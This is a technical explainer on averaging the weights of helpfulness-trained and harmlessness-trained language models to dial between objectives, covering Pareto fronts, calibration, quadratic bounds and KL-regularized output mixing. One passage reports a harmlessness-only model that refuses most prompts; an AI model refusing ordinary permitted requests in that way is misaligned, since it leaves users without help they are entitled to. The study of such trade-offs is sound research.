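# When weight interpolation tracks alignment trade-offs and when it breaks

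## What it means for interpolated weights to track a trade-off

Weight interpolation creates a new neural network by taking a weighted average of each parameter across two or more trained networks. In language model alignment, it is mainly used to compromise between objectives. A developer trains one copy of a model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then averages the two in whatever proportion a user wants, such as 70 to 30, without further training. The usual alternative, direct training, trains a separate model for each proportion chosen in advance, so five compromises require five training runs. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) reports that two training runs, using 64,000 sampled answers in total, produce models that can be averaged in any proportion, whereas directly training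 models for five proportions takes 160,000 sampled answers.

A 70/30 average of two models' weights may not behave like a 70/30 compromise between them. A network's answers depend on its weights in a strongly nonlinear way, so the average could in principle be worse at everything than either original model. Whether it behaves like a compromise depends on how the developer trained the original models and on how "compromise" is defined.

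### The starting model, the rewards and the penalty

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on demonstration answers. Preference training starts from the resulting model and adjusts it so that its answers earn higher scores from a reward model, a separate network trained on judgments about which of two answers is better. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). Competing objectives enter at this stage because one reward model can score helpfulness and another harmlessness.

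A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a language model that chases its scores without limit can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting, known as KL regularization. In the standard form, training looks for the model π that maximizes

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and π's answers to them, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over π's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The strength β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, even when moving further away would increase reward.

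In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026), every run begins from the same starting model, the penalty is defined relative to it, and its scores are the baseline for the other models. The starting model also matters for averaging, because copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model inherit its neuron order. Shuffling a layer's neurons and rerouting the connections to match leaves a network's output unchanged, so two networks trained from separate random initializations will usually have their neurons in different orders. Naively averaging them mixes unrelated parts, which, according to *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), destroys what the networks have learned.

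What fine-tuning adds to a model is its delta, δ = θ − θ₀, where θ stands for all the weights of the fine-tuned model and θ₀ for those of the starting model. Many alignment experiments restrict the delta by means of LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns a small update beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, and α is a fixed scaling constant. Karouzos and Aletras use r = 8, so the delta for each adapted weight matrix has rank at most eight, even though it has the same dimensions as W₀.

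### Averaging two models, or N

For a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model the interpolated weights are

θ(λ) = λ · θ_help + (1 − λ) · θ_harm

with the merge weight λ running from 0 to 1. For N endpoint models the formula is Σλᵢθᵢ, where no λᵢ is negative and together they sum to one. Because they sum to one, the same model can be written as θ₀ + Σλᵢδᵢ: take the starting model and add a share of each delta.

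Averaging LoRA adapters can mean two different things. The mixing formula in Karouzos and Aletras sums the weighted products, Σλᵢ · BᵢAᵢ, which is equivalent to interpolating the full weight matrices. Tsoi and Dönmez merge the adapters tensor by tensor, averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiplying the results. The two methods agree at the endpoints but can differ everywhere in between. Halfway between two models, the first method gives ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂. The second gives ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁), which scales each model's own update to a quarter of its original size and adds two cross terms that neither model trained.

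### Helpfulness against harmlessness, from λ = 0 to λ = 1

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) lists scores for two typical endpoints. The model trained only for helpfulness scores 1.91 on helpfulness and −1.15 on harmlessness, while the model trained only for harmlessness scores −0.83 on helpfulness and 1.62 on harmlessness. Such endpoints can behave in extreme ways. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), the harmlessness-only model refuses most prompts, so it gets the best harmlessness score and the worst helpfulness score of the models compared.

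Each interpolated model can be plotted as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical. At λ = 0 the interpolated model is the harmlessness model, at the upper left (−0.83, 1.62). As λ rises to 1, the point moves to the lower right (1.91, −1.15). Both endpoints are fixed in advance, so only the path between them is of interest.

If the route were a straight line, the model halfway along would score about 0.54 and 0.24. A user who cares equally about both objectives would value it at 0.39, the mean of the two scores. That user values the harmlessness model at 0.40 and the helpfulness model at 0.38, so the mixture is no improvement on choosing the better of the two. Anyone can also reach any point on the straight line without changing the weights, by randomly choosing which of the two models answers each prompt and adjusting the odds. Interpolation is useful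 when the route curves above and to the right of the line, so that models in the middle keep most of both qualities. When the route falls below the line, interpolation does worse than random choice.

The curve can bulge no further than the Pareto front, the set of attainable results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Direct training aims at a single point on this front. A user with preference weight μ on helpfulness values a model at μ · R_help + (1 − μ) · R_harm, and direct training uses this sum as its reward (for N objectives, Σμᵢ · Rᵢ), usually with the KL penalty as before. Each value of μ needs its own training run.

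### Four standards of fidelity

The weakest thing to ask of the route is that it have no barrier, meaning no drop below the straight-line average of the endpoints' scores. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, made this the first of two working hypotheses behind their method, which trains one model per reward and interpolates. For every reward R_k and every choice of merge weights,

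R_k(Σλᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σλᵢ · R_k(θᵢ)

They call the property linear mode connectivity, a term they took from supervised learning and extended to several rewards. The older definition of a barrier, as Crisostomi gives it, compares the worst loss on the path with the plain mean of the two endpoint losses, which assumes the endpoints perform about equally well. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model perform differently on both rewards, so the baseline has to change along the path from one model's score to the other's.

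A user adjusting the weights will also want each reward to change monotonically, so that putting more weight on helpfulness never reduces it. Karouzos and Aletras count "reversals", the cases where an objective's mean score falls between neighboring settings even though its weight rises.

A much more demanding requirement is that the interpolated models match directly trained ones. This is the practical form of the other hypothesis in *Rewarded soups*, which says that the interpolated models form a Pareto coverage set, meaning that each point on the front can be reached with some λ. Rame and colleagues tested both hypotheses on text, image and robot-control tasks and judged them well supported.

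Last, the dial should be calibrated, meaning that of all the models on the path, a user with preference weight μ should value the one at λ = μ most. The second hypothesis does not guarantee this. Rame and colleagues prove that if the hypothesis holds, some λ is optimal for each μ, but this λ need not equal μ. They recommend either setting λ = μ, which came close to optimal in their image-captioning test, or choosing λ on held-out examples. Tsoi and Dönmez apply a stricter test, comparing the merged model for each target μ with a model trained directly at that μ. A merged model can fail this test because the front is poor or because the dial is miscalibrated. Tsoi and Dönmez describe merging as a heuristic because it never evaluates the training objective at the target weight.

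The invented scores in the table illustrate how a path can meet one of these standards and miss another. Each cell gives helpfulness, then harmlessness. The top row shows direct training at μ = 0, 0.25 and so on. Each of the other four rows shows an imaginary interpolation path, with λ set to the same values.

| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Standards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0 / 10 | 4.4 / 9.4 | 7.5 / 7.5 | 9.4 / 4.4 | 10 / 0 | (yardstick) |
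| Skewed path | 0 / 10 | 7.5 / 7.5 | 9.1 / 5.0 | 9.8 / 2.5 | 10 / 0 | calibration |
| Shallow path | 0 / 10 | 3.2 / 9.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 9.0 / 3.2 | 10 / 0 | match with direct training |
| Sagging path | 0 / 10 | 1 / 6 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 1 | 10 / 0 | no barrier, match, calibration |
| Overshooting path | 0 / 10 | 4.5 / 10.3 | 7.6 / 7.6 | 10.3 / 4.5 | 10 / 0 | monotonicity, and calibration at the ends |

The skewed path follows the same curve as direct training but moves along it too fast as λ increases. Setting λ = 0.5 for an even balance gives scores of 9.1 and 5.0, although λ = 0.25 would give 7.5 and 7.5. Relabeling the λ settings would fix this. It would not help the shallow path, where λ gives the right balance at all five settings but the models are worse than direct training could make them. The sagging path is monotone but useless, because a user who wants balance would do better with either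 endpoint. The overshooting path breaks monotonicity harmlessly, because mixing in a little of the second model improves the first even at its own specialty. Rame and colleagues found a case of this with two reward models that score how images look.

The skewed path also shows that the usual check of the no-barrier hypothesis is weaker than the hypothesis itself. Rame and colleagues check whether the plotted curve lies above the straight line joining the endpoints. The inequality is stricter because it compares each reward's scores at the same λ. If the skewed path had already reached 9.1 and 5.0 at λ = 0.25, it would still lie on the front and well above the line, but its harmlessness of 5.0 would fall short of the 7.5 that the inequality requires there. A plot that doesn't mark the values of λ can therefore support a claim about the front, but not about how λ controls the trade-off.

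### Measuring a front whose true position is unknown

Researchers usually compare whole fronts by reducing each to one number, the hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area covered together by a set of rectangles, one for each model. Each rectangle has the model's point at one corner and a shared reference point, chosen to be bad on both scores, at the opposite corner. A larger area means a better front. Karouzos and Aletras measure it this way after rescaling the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the curve and an ideal point, so lower is better in their figures.

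Hypervolume depends on how many models the researcher samples and where they fall. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the five direct-training results in the table cover an area of about 73 and the five skewed ones about 66, although all ten lie on a single curve. Both areas would approach 83 as sampling became finer. This matters in practice because sampling more interpolated models takes almost no compute. Karouzos and Aletras evaluate interpolation at eleven settings and direct training at five. On one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the helpfulness–harmlessness hypervolume is 0.7426 for interpolation and 0.7409 for the better-scoring of two sets of directly trained models, a difference small enough that the six extra points could account for it.

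A method can have a large hypervolume and still give users poor control over the trade-off. On a summarization task in *Bone Soups* (2025), a method that states the desired rewards in the prompt has the highest hypervolume but does badly on controllability, with only six points on its front. Some researchers therefore score the two separately, as in *Beyond Compromise* (2026), which lists a "preference compliance" measure next to hypervolume.

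Nobody knows where the true Pareto front lies. Better data, a better algorithm or a better starting model could push it outward, and Rame and colleagues conclude that the front has to be defined relative to a training procedure. They therefore hold everything else constant and take direct training as the reference. In *PEO* (2025), interpolating a helpfulness and a harmlessness model gives a consistent front, but a different training method then gives a better one. Karouzos and Aletras train two adapters jointly under changing mixtures, and on Qwen3.5-9B their even compromise beats all ten directly trained models on both scores, including those trained for a single objective. The single-objective models were therefore well short of what the network could do, and interpolated weights that match direct training may only be matching a mediocre recipe.

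The directly trained models can also be a noisy reference. Tsoi and Dönmez trained one model per preference weight, with a single random seed. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the directly trained models score 4.47, 3.54, 5.80 and 4.75 on helpfulness. The score falls in two of the three steps, so direct training itself fails the monotonicity standard. At 0.7 the merged model scores 5.09, which is between the scores of the directly trained models at 0.6 and 0.8 but 1.55 above the one at 0.7. With only one seed, we can't tell how much of that gap is interpolation error and how much is bad luck in the training run at 0.7.

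Two models can also differ in score merely because one drifted further from its starting point, which gave it more room to gain reward. For this reason, *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), which trains a 7-billion-parameter model directly on weighted sums of helpfulness and harmlessness, holds the KL divergence at a fixed target instead of fixing β. An interpolated model has no β of its own, and its distance from the starting model depends on the averaging. Unless the experimenter measures that distance, a comparison with direct training may be between models that drifted by very different amounts.

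## The quadratic model: when the best compromise lies between the trained weights

The main mathematical argument for interpolation, in an appendix to *Rewarded soups*, assumes that each reward peaks at its own endpoint model and falls off quadratically as the weights move away from it. This simplification lets Rame and colleagues calculate where the best compromise lies and how much a user loses by considering only weighted averages. The quadratic is a second-order Taylor approximation, which is reliable only over short distances, so the argument applies to endpoint models whose weights stay close together.

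If training includes a KL penalty, each endpoint maximizes its penalized reward, R − β · KL, rather than the raw reward. The argument still works when every run uses the same β. Because the preference weights sum to one, a weighted sum of penalized rewards equals the weighted sum of the rewards minus the same penalty.

### Equal curvature in every direction

In the simplest case each reward falls equally fast in all directions:

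R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i · ‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here θ_i is the endpoint model for reward i, ‖θ − θ_i‖ is the distance from it, and the positive number η_i is the curvature, which sets how steeply the reward falls. Direct training looks for the weights that maximize Σμ_iR_i. At the maximum the slope is zero, so

Σμ_iη_i(θ − θ_i) = 0, which gives θ = Σμ_iη_iθ_i / Σμ_iη_i

The solution is a weighted average of the endpoint models, with each λ_i proportional to μ_iη_i. Interpolation can therefore produce every model that ideal direct training would.

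Interpolation reaches the best compromise at λ = μ only if the curvatures are equal. Suppose two endpoint models lie a distance of 1 apart, with η = 1 for the first reward and η = 4 for the second, and the user cares equally about both. The best mixture then gives the second model a share of 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, which leaves the user's combined reward 0.40 below what it would be if both rewards were at their peaks. At λ = 0.5 the shortfall is 0.625, which is worse than the 0.5 from using the second model alone. The even mixture is still on the Pareto front, so the only error is in the choice of λ.

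Curvature depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every score from a reward model doubles its η, so a dial can be miscalibrated merely because two reward models use different scales. For two endpoint models, the correction needs only their scores. Let λ be the second model's share and μ the user's weight on the second reward. Let G₁ = R₁(θ₁) − R₁(θ₂) be the amount by which the first model beats the second on the first reward, and let G₂ be the second model's lead on the second reward. The best setting is

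λ = μG₂ / ((1 − μ)G₁ + μG₂)

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* reports scores for helpfulness and harmlessness models that give leads of 2.74 and 2.77. For an even preference, the formula gives λ = 0.50, so under the quadratic model, setting λ equal to the preference weight is almost exactly right for this pair.

### When curvature differs between parameters

Some parameters may matter a great deal for helpfulness and hardly at all for harmlessness. To allow for this, Rame and colleagues give each reward a separate curvature η_i^j for every parameter j (the j is a label, not a power):

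R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − Σ_j η_i^j · (θ^j − θ_i^j)²

This form leaves out interactions between parameters, which means the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is diagonal. The proof also works if a single rotation of the axes removes the interactions for both rewards.

Each parameter now poses its own small problem. Setting the slope to zero for parameter j gives the ideal share of the second model for that parameter alone:

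λ^j = μη₂^j / ((1 − μ)η₁^j + μη₂^j)

Direct training can give every parameter its own ideal value, whereas interpolation has to use one λ for all of them. The reward lost through this restriction is

Σ_j p_j(λ − λ^j)², where p_j = ((1 − μ)η₁^j + μη₂^j) · (θ₁^j − θ₂^j)²

The factor p_j is large for parameters where the endpoint models differ and the user's reward is sensitive. The best single λ is the average of the λ^j weighted by p_j, which gives the same formula in G₁ and G₂ as before. The remaining loss is the weighted variance of the λ^j multiplied by (1 − μ)G₁ + μG₂. Interpolation is exact when the ideal share λ^j is the same for every parameter, and it gets worse as these shares spread out. This is why some merging methods use separate coefficients for different parameters or layers.

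To limit the spread, Rame and colleagues define M as the largest ratio, over all parameters, between the two rewards' curvatures for the same parameter, with the larger curvature on top. Every λ^j must then lie between μ/(μ + (1 − μ)M) and μM/(μM + 1 − μ). A standard result, the Bhatia–Davis inequality, limits the variance of any quantity confined between a and b with mean m to at most (b − m)(m − a). Substituting these values gives

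loss ≤ μ²(1 − μ)²(MG₁ − G₂)(MG₂ − G₁) / [(μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M) · ((1 − μ)G₁ + μG₂)]

When G₁ and G₂ both equal 1, this simplifies to

loss ≤ μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / (μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M)

The table gives the value of this bound for several curvature ratios and preferences.

| Largest curvature ratio M | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.25 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
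| 4 | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.113 | 0.167 |
| Limit as M grows | 0.090 | 0.188 | 0.250 |

The bound in the bottom row rules out nothing. With gaps of 1, the best weighted average of the trained weights always falls μ(1 − μ) short of having both rewards at their peaks. No model can exceed both peaks, so the average can never fall short of the best model by more than μ(1 − μ), and for large M the bound adds nothing to this. M could well be large in practice, since it is a maximum over billions of parameters, and a single parameter that barely affects one of the rewards is enough to raise it. Rame and colleagues plot the bound for M = 2 and M = 10 but do not estimate M for a trained network. They use the bound to explain why strongly opposed rewards should merge less well, since such rewards are likely to have more dissimilar curvatures. The variance formula is more informative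 than the bound, because a few extreme parameters with small p_j add little to the loss.

### An example with two parameters

Take a network with only two parameters, x and y. The first endpoint model is at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). The first reward has curvatures 0.8 and 0.2, and the second has them the other way round:

R₁ = 1 − 0.8x² − 0.2y²

R₂ = 1 − 0.2(x − 1)² − 0.8(y − 1)²

Each endpoint model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, so a user with μ = 1/2 values each at 0.5. Every weighted average lies on the diagonal x = y = λ, where R₁ = 1 − λ² and R₂ = 1 − (1 − λ)². The best average for this user is the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.75 on both rewards.

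The ideal shares are 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2 for x and 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8 for y, so the optimum is (0.2, 0.8), off the diagonal. The first reward there is 1 − 0.8 · 0.04 − 0.2 · 0.64 = 0.84, and by symmetry the second is also 0.84. Interpolation loses 0.09, exactly the limit the table gives for M = 4, so the bound cannot be tightened in general.

The difference is easier to see when the preference is uneven. With μ = 0.25, the best average scores 0.94 on the first reward and 0.44 on the second, while the true optimum scores 0.93 and 0.68. Direct training would raise the less important reward by more than half while lowering the other by only 0.01.

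If the curvatures become even more lopsided, x eventually affects only the first reward and y only the second. The two objectives then don't conflict, because both rewards peak at (0, 1). But averaging scores only 0.75, because it moves each parameter only halfway to its best value. Averaging can therefore fall short of direct training even when the objectives are easy to reconcile.

*Bone Soups* uses a similar example to argue against merging single-reward models. Its rewards are

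r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The endpoint models are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the optimum is (2, −0.6), but λ = 0.5 gives (2, 0). The user's combined reward is −2.6 at the optimum and −3.5 at the average, a shortfall of 0.9. Most of the shortfall comes from miscalibrating λ. The leads are G₁ = 8 and G₂ = 20, so the best setting is λ = 20/28, or about 0.71, which raises the reward to −2.86. This recovers about 0.64 of the shortfall, and no single λ can recover the remaining 0.26.

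### What the shape of a measured curve reveals

Along the line between two endpoint models, the quadratic picture makes a prediction that doesn't depend on how curvature is distributed among the parameters:

R₁(λ) = R₁(θ₁) − λ²G₁

R₂(λ) = R₂(θ₂) − (1 − λ)²G₂

Each reward falls as the model moves away from the endpoint trained for it, slowly at first and then faster. Because λ² is never greater than λ between 0 and 1, the reward never drops below the straight line between its endpoint scores, so there is no barrier. At the midpoint, each reward has lost only a quarter of the difference between those scores. For the helpfulness and harmlessness models above, the predicted midpoint scores are about 1.23 and 0.93, each roughly 0.7 above the straight line. Evaluating a single merged model at the midpoint would test this prediction.

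A reward breaks the rule if it rises as the weights move away from its own endpoint. Unless sampling noise explains the rise, either the endpoint was not at that reward's peak or the quadratic model is wrong. The shape of the curve can help show which. If training stopped short of the peak, the line between the endpoints may pass closer to the peak before moving away, so the reward rises once and then falls. A reward that falls and then rises again cannot come from a quadratic with a peak, or from any other function that curves downward everywhere.

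The overshoot in the image-generation test of *Rewarded soups*, seen when the second model's share was 0.1 or 0.2, fits the first explanation. Rame and colleagues had trained the first model indirectly, by discarding the lower-scoring half of 10,000 generated images and fine-tuning on the rest, with more weight on images that scored higher. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the model reaches the maximum of its reward. KL regularization can also produce an overshoot, because a model at the peak of the penalized reward can usually still gain raw reward by moving further from the reference model. A difference between training and test prompts can have the same effect.

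A monotone curve can also depart from the prediction. Rame and colleagues trained one image-captioning model on BLEU1 and another on ROUGE, two measures of word overlap with human captions. ROUGE followed a quadratic curve, but BLEU1 changed in a straight line. That line doesn't flatten near the BLEU1-trained model, so the model was probably not at its peak on the test images either.

The table above also implies that interpolation should lose least when the target weight is near 0 or 1. But when Tsoi and Dönmez merged a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model with a target weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the merged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness. This is weak evidence against the quadratic model, because it rests on a single seed and their way of merging LoRA adapters takes the merged models off the straight line the formulas apply to.

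### Endpoints trained on mixed rewards

*Bone Soups* reduces the remaining error by training each endpoint model on a mix of both rewards. In its example, one model maximizes 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂ and the other 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂. Their optima are much closer together than the single-reward optima, and the midpoint, about (2, −0.58), is very close to the true optimum at (2, −0.6).

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, apply the same idea outside language modeling and prove a theorem about it. Their system, SAGE, generates the movements of another car in order to test self-driving software. One objective is adversariality, meaning that the other car causes a collision or a near miss, and the second is realism. The adversarial endpoint model gives a share b of its training reward to adversariality and 1 − b to realism, and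 the realism model reverses the shares. In the experiments b was 0.9. (The paper writes β for this share, which here stands for KL strength.)

The theorem replaces exact quadratics with two weaker conditions. Each reward must be L-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, and m-strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward at least as much as a quadratic hill of fixed curvature m. The theorem also requires each endpoint to be the exact optimum of its mixed reward. A further assumption is needed because SAGE learns from pairs of better and worse trajectories: Nie and colleagues assume that this amounts to maximizing the underlying rewards with a KL penalty. If all of this holds, then for a user with weight μ on adversariality,

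best possible reward − best interpolated reward ≤ C · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The proof begins from the fact that, on a strongly concave hill, a point where the slope is small must be nearly as high as the summit. The user's reward is a combination of the two training rewards, c₁ times the first plus c₂ times the second, where c₁ = (μ + b − 1)/(2b − 1) and c₂ = (b − μ)/(2b − 1). Its slope is the same combination of their slopes. Each training reward has zero slope at its own endpoint, and smoothness limits how much slope it can gain on the way to the other. The result is

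C = max(|c₁|L₁, |c₂|L₂)² / (2m_μ)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the smoothness constants of the two training rewards, and m_μ is the strong-concavity constant of the user's reward. (The published proof exchanges μ and 1 − μ partway through. The coefficients here follow the definition of μ in the theorem.)

This bound is loose because the last step assumes the worst λ on the line instead of the best. For example, with single-reward endpoints that have identical curvature in every direction and a user with μ = 1/2, interpolation loses nothing, but the bound is still a quarter of the gap between the endpoints. The bound's dependence on distance is more useful than its constant. Halving the distance between the endpoint models cuts the bound to a quarter if the other quantities stay the same.

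For quadratic rewards with equal curvature, Nie and colleagues also show that interpolation is exactly optimal for every μ between 1 − b and b, at λ = (μ + b − 1)/(2b − 1), where λ is the adversarial model's share. With b = 0.9, the covered range is 0.1 to 0.9, and a user with μ = 0.7 should choose λ = 0.75. A user who cares only about adversariality loses 1 percent of the gap between the two single-objective optima. Lowering b toward 0.5 brings the endpoints closer together but narrows the covered range, although the paper's commentary mistakenly says the opposite. In driving simulations, interpolating the weights produced more realistic scenarios at any given level of adversariality than mixing the two models' outputs, but this comparison did not include direct training.

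### Long training and large deltas

Both sets of results assume that the endpoint models are fully trained and close together. These requirements can conflict, because longer training may bring a model nearer to its optimum but move it further from the starting model. The formulas don't include training time or specify the distance at which the approximation stops working.

Some direct evidence supports the quadratic form for small deltas. In *MAP*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) merged image classifiers whose deltas were 1 to 2 percent of the size of the pretrained weights, measured by summing absolute values. They then fitted a quadratic function of the merge coefficients to the merged models' accuracy. It accounted for about 95 percent of the variation with two tasks and 98 percent with three, but only 87 percent with eight. A good fit shows that the surface is smooth enough for a quadratic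 to describe, but not that each score peaks at its own endpoint, which the derivation above also needs.

Larger changes to the weights can produce a curve quite unlike a quadratic. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in random directions and measured knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed the same within a certain distance and then collapsed. A quadratic fitted in the middle of such a plateau has no curvature, so it predicts no loss at any distance. The plateaus appeared in tests that count each answer as right or wrong, while measures based on the probabilities of answers changed smoothly. A quadratic could therefore describe a model's probabilities reasonably well and still fail to predict a sudden loss of correct or safe answers.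 Interpolation follows the line between two trained models rather than a random direction. When they moved Qwen2.5-7B in the direction of ordinary fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the stable region was narrower and its edge sharper.

The evidence on long training is mixed. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs for news summarization and image captioning, and the merged models still gave good fronts. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, T5-Base, separately on seven tasks for up to 2,048 steps. Between steps 256 and 2,048, the separate models' average accuracy rose from 78.2 to 81.9 percent, but every merging method except plain averaging lost at least 2.4 points. Plain averaging peaked at 65.2 percent after 1,024 steps and stayed there, although it was generally the weakest method.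 Longer training hurt merges of LoRA adapters more than merges of fully fine-tuned models. The tasks were classification and question answering, not competing alignment rewards, so the thresholds may not carry over.

Horoi and colleagues trace the damage to late training steps, when the models memorize a few difficult examples. Merging then erases what they memorized. The quadratic model can't represent this explanation because it doesn't distinguish rewards on training data from rewards on new data. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that does, by splitting a merged model's error into a part due to incomplete training and a part due to poor generalization to new examples. More fine-tuning steps reduce the first part but raise the upper bound on the second, so merged performance can improve and then decline. The experiments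 cover only image classifiers, and the theory concerns average performance across tasks, so neither shows how long helpfulness and harmlessness models can train before the compromises between them get worse.

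## Why mixing outputs is exact under KL regularization, and when mixing weights approximates it

The quadratic model assumes a particular shape for the rewards. Another argument for interpolation avoids this assumption by starting from the models' outputs. Under KL regularization, an exact formula computes the answer probabilities of an ideal directly trained model from those of the endpoint models. Averaging weights works to the extent that the averaged network's outputs match this formula.

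### The best compromise is a product

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training could assign any probability to each possible answer y. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the training objective, E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

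Only the KL term depends on π, so the best model is π*, which makes that term zero. Training in effect multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β). With β = 0.1, if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

If every run uses the same β, endpoint model i has probabilities π_i ∝ π_ref · exp(R_i/β), where ∝ means "equal after rescaling to add up to one". Direct training on the weighted reward Σμ_iR_i gives π_ref · exp(Σμ_iR_i/β), again rescaled. Each factor exp(R_i/β) is proportional to π_i/π_ref, so

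π_μ ∝ π_ref · Π(π_i/π_ref)^μ_i = Π π_i^μ_i

The reference model cancels because the preference weights sum to one. The ideal compromise can therefore be computed without knowing the rewards, by raising each endpoint's probability for an answer to the power μ_i, multiplying the results and rescaling. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* builds its method on this rule and extends it to other penalties, which require averaging a quantity other than the logarithm of the probability.

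A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Averaging two models' logits h₁ and h₂ with weights μ₁ and μ₂ is the same as multiplying powers of their probabilities and renormalizing, because exp(μ₁h₁ + μ₂h₂) equals exp(h₁)^μ₁ · exp(h₂)^μ₂. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves this equivalence for a trained model mixed with its reference model.

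### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. Answer 1 is ideal for the first reward and worthless for the second, answer 2 is the reverse, and answer 3 is a fairly good compromise. With β = 0.1 the formulas give these results:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Second reward | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
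| First endpoint model | 95.3% | 0.004% | 4.7% |
| Second endpoint model | 0.004% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Product of the two, μ = 0.5 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% |
| Average of their probabilities | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.7% |

The product gives the compromise, answer 3, about 79% of the time, although each model alone rarely gives it. The two models' logits are (10, 0, 7) and (0, 10, 7), so their average is (5, 5, 7), which favors answer 3. Averaging the probabilities instead gives answer 3 only about 5% of the time. This is equivalent to choosing one of the two models at random to write the answer, so the expected rewards fall on the straight line between the two models' rewards, which any useful interpolation has to beat. The even-handed user's combined reward, after the KL penalty, is 0.61 for the product and 0.48 for the averaged probabilities.

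The gap between the product and the average depends on how far training has moved the models from the reference model. With β = 1, the endpoints stay close to the reference, and answer 3 gets 38% from the product and 35% from the average.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two rules by what each minimizes. The product minimizes the weighted average of KL(π ‖ π_i), which is large if π often gives an answer that one endpoint almost never gives. Averaging probabilities minimizes the weighted average of KL(π_i ‖ π), which is large if π almost never gives an answer that one endpoint often gives. The product therefore favors answers that both endpoints are reasonably likely to give, and it consistently did better in the paper's text-generation tests.

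Mixing outputs depends on the KL penalty. Without it, each endpoint would always give the answer that scores highest on its own reward, and its probabilities would not show how the other answers compare. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* gives an example in which one of these other answers is worth 0.5 on both rewards and another is worth 0. Swapping their values leaves both endpoint models unchanged, so no method that uses only the endpoints' probabilities could identify the good compromise.

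### Small errors in the endpoints

The product rule assumes that each endpoint is the exact optimum for its reward. Real training only approximates this, and the product is sensitive to errors that barely affect the endpoints. Suppose each endpoint in the example gives answer 3 a probability of 0.5% instead of 4.7% and moves the difference to its favorite answer. Each endpoint's penalized reward drops by only 0.003. But in the even mixture, answer 3 falls from 79% to 28%, and the penalized combined reward drops by 0.060, almost twenty times as much. Such errors are easy to make because reinforcement learning trains on answers the model samples and gets little information about rare ones.

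A theorem in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* limits the damage. Let p_i be the exact optimum for reward i and π_i the model that training actually produced. Suppose that log π_i(y) and log p_i(y) never differ by more than L for any answer, and that KL(π_ref ‖ π_i) and KL(π_ref ‖ p_i) are both at most C. Then

loss from mixing imperfect endpoints ≤ 2 · exp(C) · L

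The paper treats C as a small constant, on the grounds that the penalty and early stopping keep the models near the reference. But in the three-answer example, KL(π_ref ‖ p_i) is about 3.3, so exp(C) is about 27. Even an error of L = 0.1 then gives a bound of 5.3, although the rewards only range from 0 to 1.

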